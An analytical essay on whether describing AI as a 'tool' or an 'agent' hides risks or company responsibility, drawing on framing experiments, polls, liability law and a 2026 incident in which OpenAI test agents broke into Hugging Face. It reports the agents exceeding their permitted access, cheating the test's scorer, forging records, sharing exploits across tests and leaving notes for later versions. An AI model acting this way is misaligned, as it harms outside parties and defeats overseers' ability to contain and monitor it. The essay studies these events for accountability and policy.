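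This fits the guess that words matter most to newcomers, and suggests that a legislator who uses AI every day may be hard to influence with vocabulary alone. But both experiments measured who gets credit or blame after the fact, and a person can blame an AI system for bad advice without suspecting that training might give it an unwanted goal. Researchers also disagree about how seeing AI as human-like should affect perceived risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of chatbots that help with decisions such as investments, predicts an effect but not its direction.

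Outside the laboratory, people don't all think of AI as a tool. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over a year. They sorted these into 20 common types and found that the metaphors became 34 percent more human-like over that period. People's metaphors also predicted how much they trusted AI. That correlation can't show that the metaphor came first, since someone who already distrusts AI companies may well choose "thief".

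*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias, which still worried participants more. The headlines differed in the claims they made, so the experiments tested the effect of information more than wording. But the results weaken one common argument for the tool framing, that talking about AI with its own goals distracts people from present harms.

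### Blame when the AI chooses the method

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what an AI system did in a story rather than what the story called it. In every version, the AI made money by hacking bank accounts. Between 52 and 56 British and American participants read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they blamed the user and how much they blamed the AI.

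| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek power and chose hacking to get money for it | 49 | 73 |

People evidently don't treat AI as a mere tool when a story makes clear that nobody ordered the harmful act. Participants shifted much of the blame from the user to the AI, although even a user who had asked only for money got a blame rating of 50. Yet they gave no more blame to an AI that wanted power than to one that chose a criminal way to carry out a request. The difference matters to regulators because clearer limits on methods might prevent the second kind of crime but do little about an AI that wants power. Participants may have been judging only the hacking, which was the same in both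 stories.

In another experiment, the story included a developer that had either skipped its security tests or ignored what they found. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Including it lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that persuading the public to see models as agents could let companies avoid blame. In this experiment, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI but still held its developer responsible, at least when they knew exactly what the developer had done wrong.

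Carro and Lagnado came closest to testing the effect of description alone when they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but participants' blame of the user fell from 50 to 28. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and their average ages were about 38 and 45.

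### What officials and the public say

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on policymakers. With the help of a think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy and tracked who engaged with the material. Emails that told a story drew about as much engagement as emails that offered expert information. The experiment did not compare "tool" with "agent", and a legislator who clicks on a link has not necessarily noticed a new risk. But it shows that researchers can randomize what thousands of legislators read about AI.

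*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Sophia Hatz and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after the public became familiar with ChatGPT. Local officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it. Democrats supported regulation more consistently than Republicans, but Republican support rose to a majority by the second survey.

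A survey like this can't test the framing claim because it doesn't vary the wording at random. Closed questions also can't show which risks officials overlook, because an official who would never have thought of an AI system acting against its instructions can still tick "very concerned" when a survey lists that risk. To find out what officials overlook, a researcher has to ask an open question before showing them a list.

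Polls of the public have the same weakness. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023 and was 50 percent in 2025. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, with no dramatic accident in between, so the public evidently became worried without one. But Pew's question doesn't separate fear of losing a job from fear of losing control of AI. A poll taken after July 2026 would have to repeat an earlier question to show whether the Hugging Face incident changed minds, and even then the incident's effect would be hard to separate from that of the warnings by AI researchers that followed it.

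### Other reasons to overlook a risk

Wording may have some effect, but other pressures on policymakers could matter far more. Five of them would have effects that the framing explanation does not predict.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Party and ideology | Lawmakers who hear the same description split along party lines, and change their minds when party leaders do |
| Lobbying | The risk appears in early drafts and disappears from final texts |
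| Competition with China | Lawmakers name the risk and still oppose rules that might slow American companies |
| Too few technical staff | Lawmakers miss technically difficult risks of every kind, including misuse |
| No visible accident | Attention jumps after an incident, even among people who go on calling AI a tool or a product |

Party affiliation explains some of the difference in local officials' support for regulation. It explains less about who notices the risk of losing control of AI, since Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a bill about it together. The response to Donald Trump's "hoax" post will be a better test. If Republican lawmakers become less worried about rogue AI and Democrats don't, while both keep using the same words for AI, party loyalty is a more likely cause than vocabulary.

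OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Lobbying may explain why late amendments narrowed SB 53's reporting duty. But the tool framing can itself be a lobbying argument. Montgomery called AI a tool while asking Congress to regulate its uses and not the technology. In such cases, persuading lobbyists to drop the word would probably just lead them to use another argument.

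The senators who answered calls for a pause by pointing to China behaved as the competition explanation predicts. But competition explains lawmakers' votes better than it explains which risks they notice, because a race with China is a reason to reject a rule but not an obvious reason to be unaware of the problem.

Congress has had little technical help of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A shortage of expertise would explain why the 18 state reports neglected both mass harm from misuse and AI whose goals conflict with people's. The tool framing would hide only the risk from conflicting goals, though it might still explain why misuse got slightly more attention.

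The surge in lawmakers' interest after the Hugging Face incident favors the last explanation in the table. Someone who supports the framing explanation could reply that the incident also changed the language, since newspapers and senators began to talk about "rogue" agents. But Hawley took up the danger while still calling AI agents a product, which weakens that reply.

### A study that could tell them apart

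The study would need state legislators and the staff who brief them. Each participant would read one page about an AI system that handles a company's files, email and purchases. Every page would give the same facts, including how the developer trained the system and what it has permission to do. Depending on the group, the page would call it an "AI tool", an "AI agent" or, as a neutral version, an "AI system". The name should appear in the heading, since a metaphor at the end of the crime report had no effect. A fourth group could read about an "agentic tool". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use this term in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* for a system that acts with some autonomy toward goals that people specify, without human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

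The first and most important question would be open-ended: what could go wrong? Coders who did not know which page a participant had read would count the risks that begin with a person's intention or mistake and those that begin with the system. Participants would then choose one witness to call from a list that included a police officer, a labor economist and a researcher who tests models for misalignment. After that, they would rate a list of risks and say which rules they supported. A final question could check whether the wording had changed their view of AI at all. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, includes a suitable question about how far generative AI systems can "make plans and work towards goals".

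If the tool framing hides risks, people who read "tool" should name fewer dangers that come from the system itself, but about as many kinds of misuse as everyone else. Their ratings of the list would then show whether the framing affected their attention or their beliefs. People who didn't think of misalignment but rate it as serious when they see it in the list overlooked it, which a good checklist would fix, while those who still rate it as trivial have a different belief about what AI can do.

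The same study could test most of the rival explanations by giving randomly chosen participants extra material. Half would read about a real break-in by AI agents. If concern had been low because there had been no accident, this should raise it by a similar amount whichever name for AI they had read. To test for a lack of expertise, some would get an extra page on how training can go wrong. Others would read that China had adopted the rule under discussion. If they then supported the rule more but named the same risks as before, competition had held them back. The researchers could compare the parties directly.

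Researchers can't assign lobbyists at random, so they would have to test the lobbying explanation with documents. They could follow each risk through successive drafts of a bill and companies' letters about the bill, and record when the risk dropped out.

The researchers would need more participants to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, the average for broad metaphorical concepts, they would need about 325 people for each name. For an effect of 0.04, the average for single words, they would need almost 10,000 for each name, which is more than the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States. An effect that small from one page would hardly matter, but years of hearing AI called a tool might add up to more, especially if people go on to look for information that fits the description, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky's participants did. To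 test that, researchers would need a legislature to let them choose at random which committees' briefings say "tool" for a whole session, and they would then ask the members the same open question at the end.

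## Does calling AI an agent hide the responsibility of the companies that build it?

In experiments, people who read about an AI that chose to commit a crime on its own shifted much of the blame from its user to the AI. After the Hugging Face incident, some critics thought OpenAI was benefiting from the same effect. One was Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. The institute quotes her as calling talk of autonomous models "a convenient framing" for OpenAI. In her view, it lets the company escape responsibility for neglecting basic engineering while presenting its models as "extremely powerful and unstoppable".

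A company accused of carelessness would rather discuss an unprecedented machine than an alert its staff dismissed. Khlaaf's worry is therefore reasonable, even if nobody at OpenAI chose the word "rogue" to draw attention away from the alert.

### The case for saying "tool"

*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The essay summarizes their longer report from Princeton. Stephanie Nguyen and Erie Meyer, both former chief technologists of federal consumer protection agencies, and their colleagues analyze the incident in terms of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which companies can be held to account.

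They count 64 days from OpenAI's first warning, on May 26, to the end of its response. Their list includes the alert that staff dismissed in June and the decision to resume testing in July, and it continues past the attack. OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that its models were responsible but did not shut down the research models until July 23. It stopped training and running them on July 25 and found one last copy still active on July 29.

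People made each of these decisions, and investigators can ask them why. The agents' motives don't explain why somebody restarted the test. A court also can't deter an agent or collect damages from it, whereas a company that expects to pay for the next break-in has a reason to improve its security.

The word "rogue" matters legally because negligence depends partly on what a careful company would have foreseen, and a rebellion by machines sounds unforeseeable. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives two reasons to think OpenAI could have foreseen the incident. ExploitGym's designers had already reported that agents taking the hacking test often broke in through a weakness other than the one provided. According to the *Financial Times*, which Newport cites, OpenAI had also been warned that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and its staff were not surprised when one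 occurred.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader theory of AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human direction. In their sense, a model can be controlled without having perfect values, through ordinary engineering such as giving a program only the access it needs, keeping records of what it does and installing fail-safes that cut it off.

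In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. A marketer and a thief might request the same persuasive email. The difference lies in who sends it and what they do with the replies, which is information the model doesn't have. Much of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model. Their argument applies well to the July 2026 incident, since the same agents could not have harmed Hugging Face from a network with no route to the internet.

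Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system that disastrously misreads its instructions would gain much power, because it would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This is a good reason to expect caution from customers, but it applies less well to how companies find out what a new model will do. OpenAI's research model had no customers and did its damage during testing, when a company is supposed to discover whether a model can be trusted.

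Lawmakers can also obscure responsibility by the verbs they choose. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to legal texts in which an AI system "makes" a decision, because people chose its data, its objective and the score at which it rejects an applicant. It recommends that statutes use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for what the software does, and keep "decide" for the person or institution that acts on the result. A legislature would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program and the error rate it must meet, instead of writing that AI verifies identity.

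This is good advice for a program that scores benefit claims. It is harder to follow for an agent that sends emails and runs commands, because no official decides whether to act on its output. None of the suggested verbs describes agents that gain administrator access and tell other agents how they did it. Brookings also says that AI systems do not choose their objectives. That is true of the objectives developers write down, but it overlooks the aims that training can produce by accident.

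### The case against saying "just a tool"

Some people who denied that the agents had gone rogue also wanted to reassure the public. Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" for the break-in, then told readers outside cybersecurity that they had little to worry about personally. He described a language model that proposed a quirky plan and a control program that carried it out. Newport wrote before the technical reports of late August, which showed hundreds of agents dividing up the work and forging records. His mistake is understandable, but it shows that someone can hold the company responsible and still underestimate what its system did.

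In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes a similar article, in which the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley said the models had not developed an agenda of their own. Häggström accepts that they were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test. But he compares them to the paperclip-making AI in a well-known thought experiment, which causes a catastrophe by pursuing its assigned goal with great skill. That AI hasn't gone rogue in Buckley's sense either, so the phrase "didn't go rogue" shouldn't reassure anyone.

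Other experts also disagreed about whether to call the behavior "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward, who says of the system, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objects that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The outside investigators later supported him, reporting that the instructions limited each agent to one weakness. Hobbhahn is willing to call the behavior rogue, but he doesn't excuse OpenAI. "You're building the AI," he says. "You have to be able to contain it."

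In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton argues that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the Hugging Face attack demonstrated both the responsibility and the lack of full control. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, had previously tried to avoid human terms for language models because attributing intent to them can absolve the people who build them. Newton was answering readers who argued that agents have no agency and therefore pose no danger. Khlaaf and Nguyen's group do not argue that, so his reply does not address much of their case.

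Two claims by Nguyen and colleagues need qualifying. They write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", which is true in the weak sense that people built, trained and ran the model. They add that OpenAI's decision-makers set the goals. OpenAI did set the goal of breaking into a practice program by a permitted route, but nobody there set the goal of learning how to fool the scorer.

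Nguyen and colleagues also see no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI could switch the agents off once it found them, but it could not get them to follow their instructions. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had agents that wanted, or at least persistently tried, to cheat on a hard task. Nguyen and colleagues can drop both claims and keep their main argument, because restarting the test was a poor decision whatever the agents were doing.

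Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society offers a way to describe the incident without making either claim. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) uses the term "delegated discretion", from a report Singh wrote with Samir Passi, for an agent's freedom to choose how to carry out its assignment. A company that gives an agent this freedom may not foresee how the agent will use it, but remains responsible for maintaining the limits on what the agent can do.

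The term fits how people already think about delegation. A bank that lets a trader choose which bonds to buy still sets the trader's limits and has to notice when the trader exceeds them. According to Singh, OpenAI failed to notice because it treated each sign as a separate problem. A researcher reading a transcript saw odd model behavior, a security system detected suspicious traffic, and an engineer saw a software service breaking down. The engineers repaired the service, and the repair then became a reason to resume.

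Singh compares this to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's staff had repeatedly judged a known fault to be an acceptable risk, until each decision to fly became an argument for the next one. The comparison supports Nguyen and colleagues' emphasis on management. It also suggests that managers need to understand the fault, which in July 2026 included agents that shared discoveries across tests meant to be separate.

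### What the investigators asked for

An investigator who sees the incident as a failure of safeguards will ask who saw each alert, who could have stopped the test and why nobody did. One who sees it as misalignment will want the agents' instructions, scoring rules, written reasoning and training history. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who start by looking for misalignment will end up building the company's defense.

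So far, investigators have mostly asked about the company, even those who talk about rogue AI. In a letter to Sam Altman, Blumenthal (2026) used the word "rogue" eight times, but he also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside audit, when its board's safety committee learned of the breaches, and why the company had released GPT-6 Astra knowing it was harder to monitor. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Josh Hawley demanded internal communications and the reasons for leaders' decisions. He also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

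Hawley called it reckless to keep testing after the agents had misbehaved. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the evidence for that charge comes from OpenAI's own account. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information they could use to assess the risks of OpenAI's models, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

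Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They called the agents dangerous "products" and did not use the word "rogue", but they still asked OpenAI to preserve any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. Three weeks later, one of the fifteen, Steve Marshall of Alabama, issued a subpoena. He warned of "rogue AI" while investigating OpenAI under a law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena demanded the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

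The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, Axios reports. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC is interested in marketing materials because a company may have deceived its customers if it advertises a product as safe while its records show otherwise. The agency can make that case without explaining why the agents misbehaved.

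The most balanced list of questions came from 29 members of the House of Representatives. Casar (2026) and his colleagues asked about warnings, monitoring and the rules for reporting incidents to senior managers. They also asked what objective the agents had, why the agents had acquired it, and what their written reasoning showed about avoiding detection or shutdown.

| Inquiry | Company decisions and safeguards | Model behavior and training |
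|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Test procedures, complaints about safeguards, staff involved | Earlier break-ins, notes left for later versions |
| House members | Warnings, monitoring, rules for reporting incidents | The agents' objective and its origin, scoring incentives, written reasoning |
| Alabama | Staff involved, people who raised concerns, safety measures | Details of the tests that led to the attack |
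| Blumenthal | Limits on the audit, the board's role, the release of GPT-6 Astra | Whether design changes make the model's reasoning harder to oversee |
| Hawley | Internal communications, leaders' reasons | Technical information about the attack |
| FTC | Safeguards, marketing, privacy policies | Records of security incidents |

These requests are not a controlled test, but they don't support the idea that saying "rogue" makes officials forget the company. If anything, officials have paid too little attention to training. The exception is the House members, who asked how the agents acquired their objective. The answer would matter beyond OpenAI. Häggström notes that Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own in which a model under test got onto the internet and hacked an outside party, and OpenAI's handling of its alerts can't explain those cases.

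OpenAI's answer to the House members shows the limits of asking companies for information. Casar called it insufficient because the company had not released the logs he wanted, though he wrote that it did reveal improper sandboxing and flawed security practices. A company may find it easier to admit to a badly sealed test environment, which it can repair, than to release records of its models' reasoning.

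Requests for evidence come at the start of a case, and the excuse that Nguyen and colleagues fear would come later. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) seven weeks before he filed his lawsuit.

OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that every major lab has found the same problem. The reply hints at a defense, that a company can hardly be careless for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. The owners of two tugboats made a similar argument in the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after the tugs sailed into a storm without working radios. They pointed out that most tugs didn't carry radios. Judge Learned Hand ruled against them, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution.

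### How courts can avoid the question

Air Canada tried an excuse close to the one Khlaaf describes. In 2022, its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight at full price and claim the bereavement discount afterward. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this argument remarkable, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a fair sign of how judges may react to similar arguments.

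American lawyers reached a similar position before language models existed. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, summarizes the law on people who act for others. It is not binding, but courts often follow it. One of its comments says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because programs are instruments of the people who use them. The user bears the consequences even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The comment thus treats a program as a tool and holds its user responsible, without assuming that anyone chose what the program did.

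Treating AI as a legal agent could help a company avoid liability. An employer normally has to pay for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, but often doesn't if the employee was on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". OpenAI's agents went far outside their assignment. If a court treated them as employees, OpenAI could argue that the attack was a frolic. If that succeeded, the plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI had supervised them carelessly. The Restatement's approach avoids this problem.

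California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Victims of AI harms have a reason to want good evidence about misalignment, because it can help show that a developer should have foreseen the harm. The law on dog bites works in much the same way. Under the traditional rule, which some American states still follow, an owner who knew the dog was dangerous is strictly liable for a bite, meaning liable even without carelessness. Arguing that the dog is not a tool and has a mind of its own doesn't help the owner, and evidence that it has bitten before makes the owner's position worse. Similarly, each published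 experiment in which a model cheats or escapes makes it harder for a developer to claim surprise. Critics who dismiss such research as industry hype may be rejecting some of their best evidence against the industry.

### Products, persons and risky agents

Some politicians have worried that companies could avoid responsibility if AI systems had legal rights of their own. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because this could relieve manufacturers of liability. A victim could not collect damages from a robot with no money. The Commission did not take up the idea.

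Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025, HB 469, would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying. It would also stop a company from escaping liability merely by labeling its system "aligned". The bill lapses unless legislators pass it before their session closes at the end of 2026.

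None of these laws depends on whether AI has goals. Goals don't determine legal personhood either, since the law grants it to corporations, which have no mind apart from the people who run them, but not to dogs, which do have goals. Declaring AI nonsentient therefore adds little to a rule that already holds people liable for what their systems do. It could do some harm if officials took it to mean that the systems cannot act against their instructions.

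Calling AI a tool or an agent can hide the developer's responsibility, depending on who else could be blamed. The Ohio bill would hold a system's owner or user responsible first, and its developer mainly for defects. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show the problem with tool language, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test. Usually the developer and the user are different. When a firm buys an agent that deletes its only backups, calling the agent a tool directs attention to the firm and its instructions, even though only the developer could have changed the training. In the experiment on AI-generated art, calling the AI an agent led people to assign more responsibility to the technologist who had built it.

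The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would hold companies responsible for their AI systems by classifying the systems as products. Victims and attorneys general could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design or a failure to warn. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable if they substantially changed it or deliberately misused it. A victim would only have to show that the system's design was unreasonably dangerous, not what the system intended. Under such a law, misalignment would be a kind of defect. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

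Product law handles physical injuries well, but many other laws depend on what somebody knew or meant. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). For example, a politician who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot falsely accuses the politician of bribery, the chatbot has no knowledge in the legal sense and its developer never heard of the accusation, so the politician might have nobody to sue.

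Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, as the law often does with people. A court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care in designing, training and testing the system, or would presume the intent that a reasonable person would have had in doing the same thing. They also argue that replacing a human agent with software should not lower the standard a company faces. Their proposal has no legal force, but it addresses the gap that Paul Ohm described to senators, where laws against hacking require an intent that prosecutors may be unable to find in either the agents or the company. The article's title is also a small counterexample to Khlaaf, since Ayres and Balkin call AI systems agents in order to hold their owners liable.

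### What liability leaves undone

Making companies liable for harm does not necessarily get anyone to look for misalignment. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies know more than the government about the risks they create, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions themselves. Regulation works better when a company could not afford to pay for all the harm it might do, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

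AI developers fit both halves of this description. They know far more about their own models than any regulator does, which is an argument for liability. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, and a company that knows its losses are capped will spend too little on preventing the largest losses. Many incidents also have no outside victim. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and called the FBI, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known about most of the more than 80 losses of control that Bonta's complaint alleges. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents.

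Liability can even discourage a company from looking for problems. An employee's memo about a worrying transcript is evidence for the next plaintiff, so a manager may prefer that nobody write it. The fifteen attorneys general seem to have anticipated this, since they demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report misconduct. In October, the company fired three safety researchers. Nguyen and colleagues consider it significant that the three had raised alarms about internal processes. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns and accuses the researchers of mishandling sensitive information.

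The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it would run them responsibly. This follows if the test was the hazard, but a developer also needs such tests to find out what its next model can do. If the halt were long, OpenAI might go on training a model while knowing less about it. The demand is sensible if OpenAI can meet it quickly by building a more secure test environment. It is risky if "responsibly" becomes so hard to prove that companies stop testing their models but keep developing them.

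Singh proposes requiring OpenAI's safety team to review the findings of researchers and security staff before anyone resumes a troubled test, a duty that liability alone would not create. The team could refuse to let the test resume and would have to record its reasons in writing. Outside evaluators would get enough time to verify their evidence, permission to examine the company's decisions as well as its models, and protection if the company disliked their conclusions. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI had agreed not to assess its investigation or its planned fixes, so even the best outside account covers the agents much better than the managers.

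Holding a company responsible can depend on recognizing that its model might act against its wishes. Singh reports that, according to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack, but the system was not running on those tests. This is a clear case of a missing safeguard. But a company would build such a monitor only if it thought a model might plan something its developers did not want. Someone who believed that agents merely execute instructions would have seen no need for the monitor, and would have little reason to blame OpenAI for leaving it off.

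Investigators still have limited time. A senator with seven minutes can ask why staff restarted the test or how training rewarded cheating, but probably not both. The first question is better for deciding who should be held responsible for what happened in July, and the second is more useful for judging whether it will happen again, at OpenAI or elsewhere. OpenAI also seems to think training matters for preventing a repeat. According to Stanciuc, it promised more monitoring and paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models until it had finished its security work.

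### Sentences with two subjects

"Rogue agents hacked Hugging Face" leaves out the company, and "OpenAI failed to secure a test" leaves out what the model did. The fifteen attorneys general included both when they wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model that then gained access to other networks "without reasonable controls or oversight", though "unleashed" is melodramatic. IAPS writes more soberly that AI systems are "increasingly autonomous" and that their developers have trouble controlling and containing them. This covers both the systems' autonomy and the developers' role, but "trouble" suggests the developers were trying to control them, which is disputed.

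A more exact description would be that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against their instructions, after staff let the test continue despite an alert. This doesn't call the agents rogue or deny that they are tools. Readers can then ask both why the agents disobeyed and why staff let them continue.

Legislators could write duties the same way. Brookings advises naming the responsible party and describing something observable, so a statute might require a developer to monitor its agents for actions that nobody authorized and to report the serious ones. "Authorized" is hard to define, because an agent can delete a firm's only backups without exceeding its permissions. Drafters would therefore have to cover such harm by asking what a reasonable customer would have agreed to, a kind of standard courts already apply to people who act on someone else's behalf.
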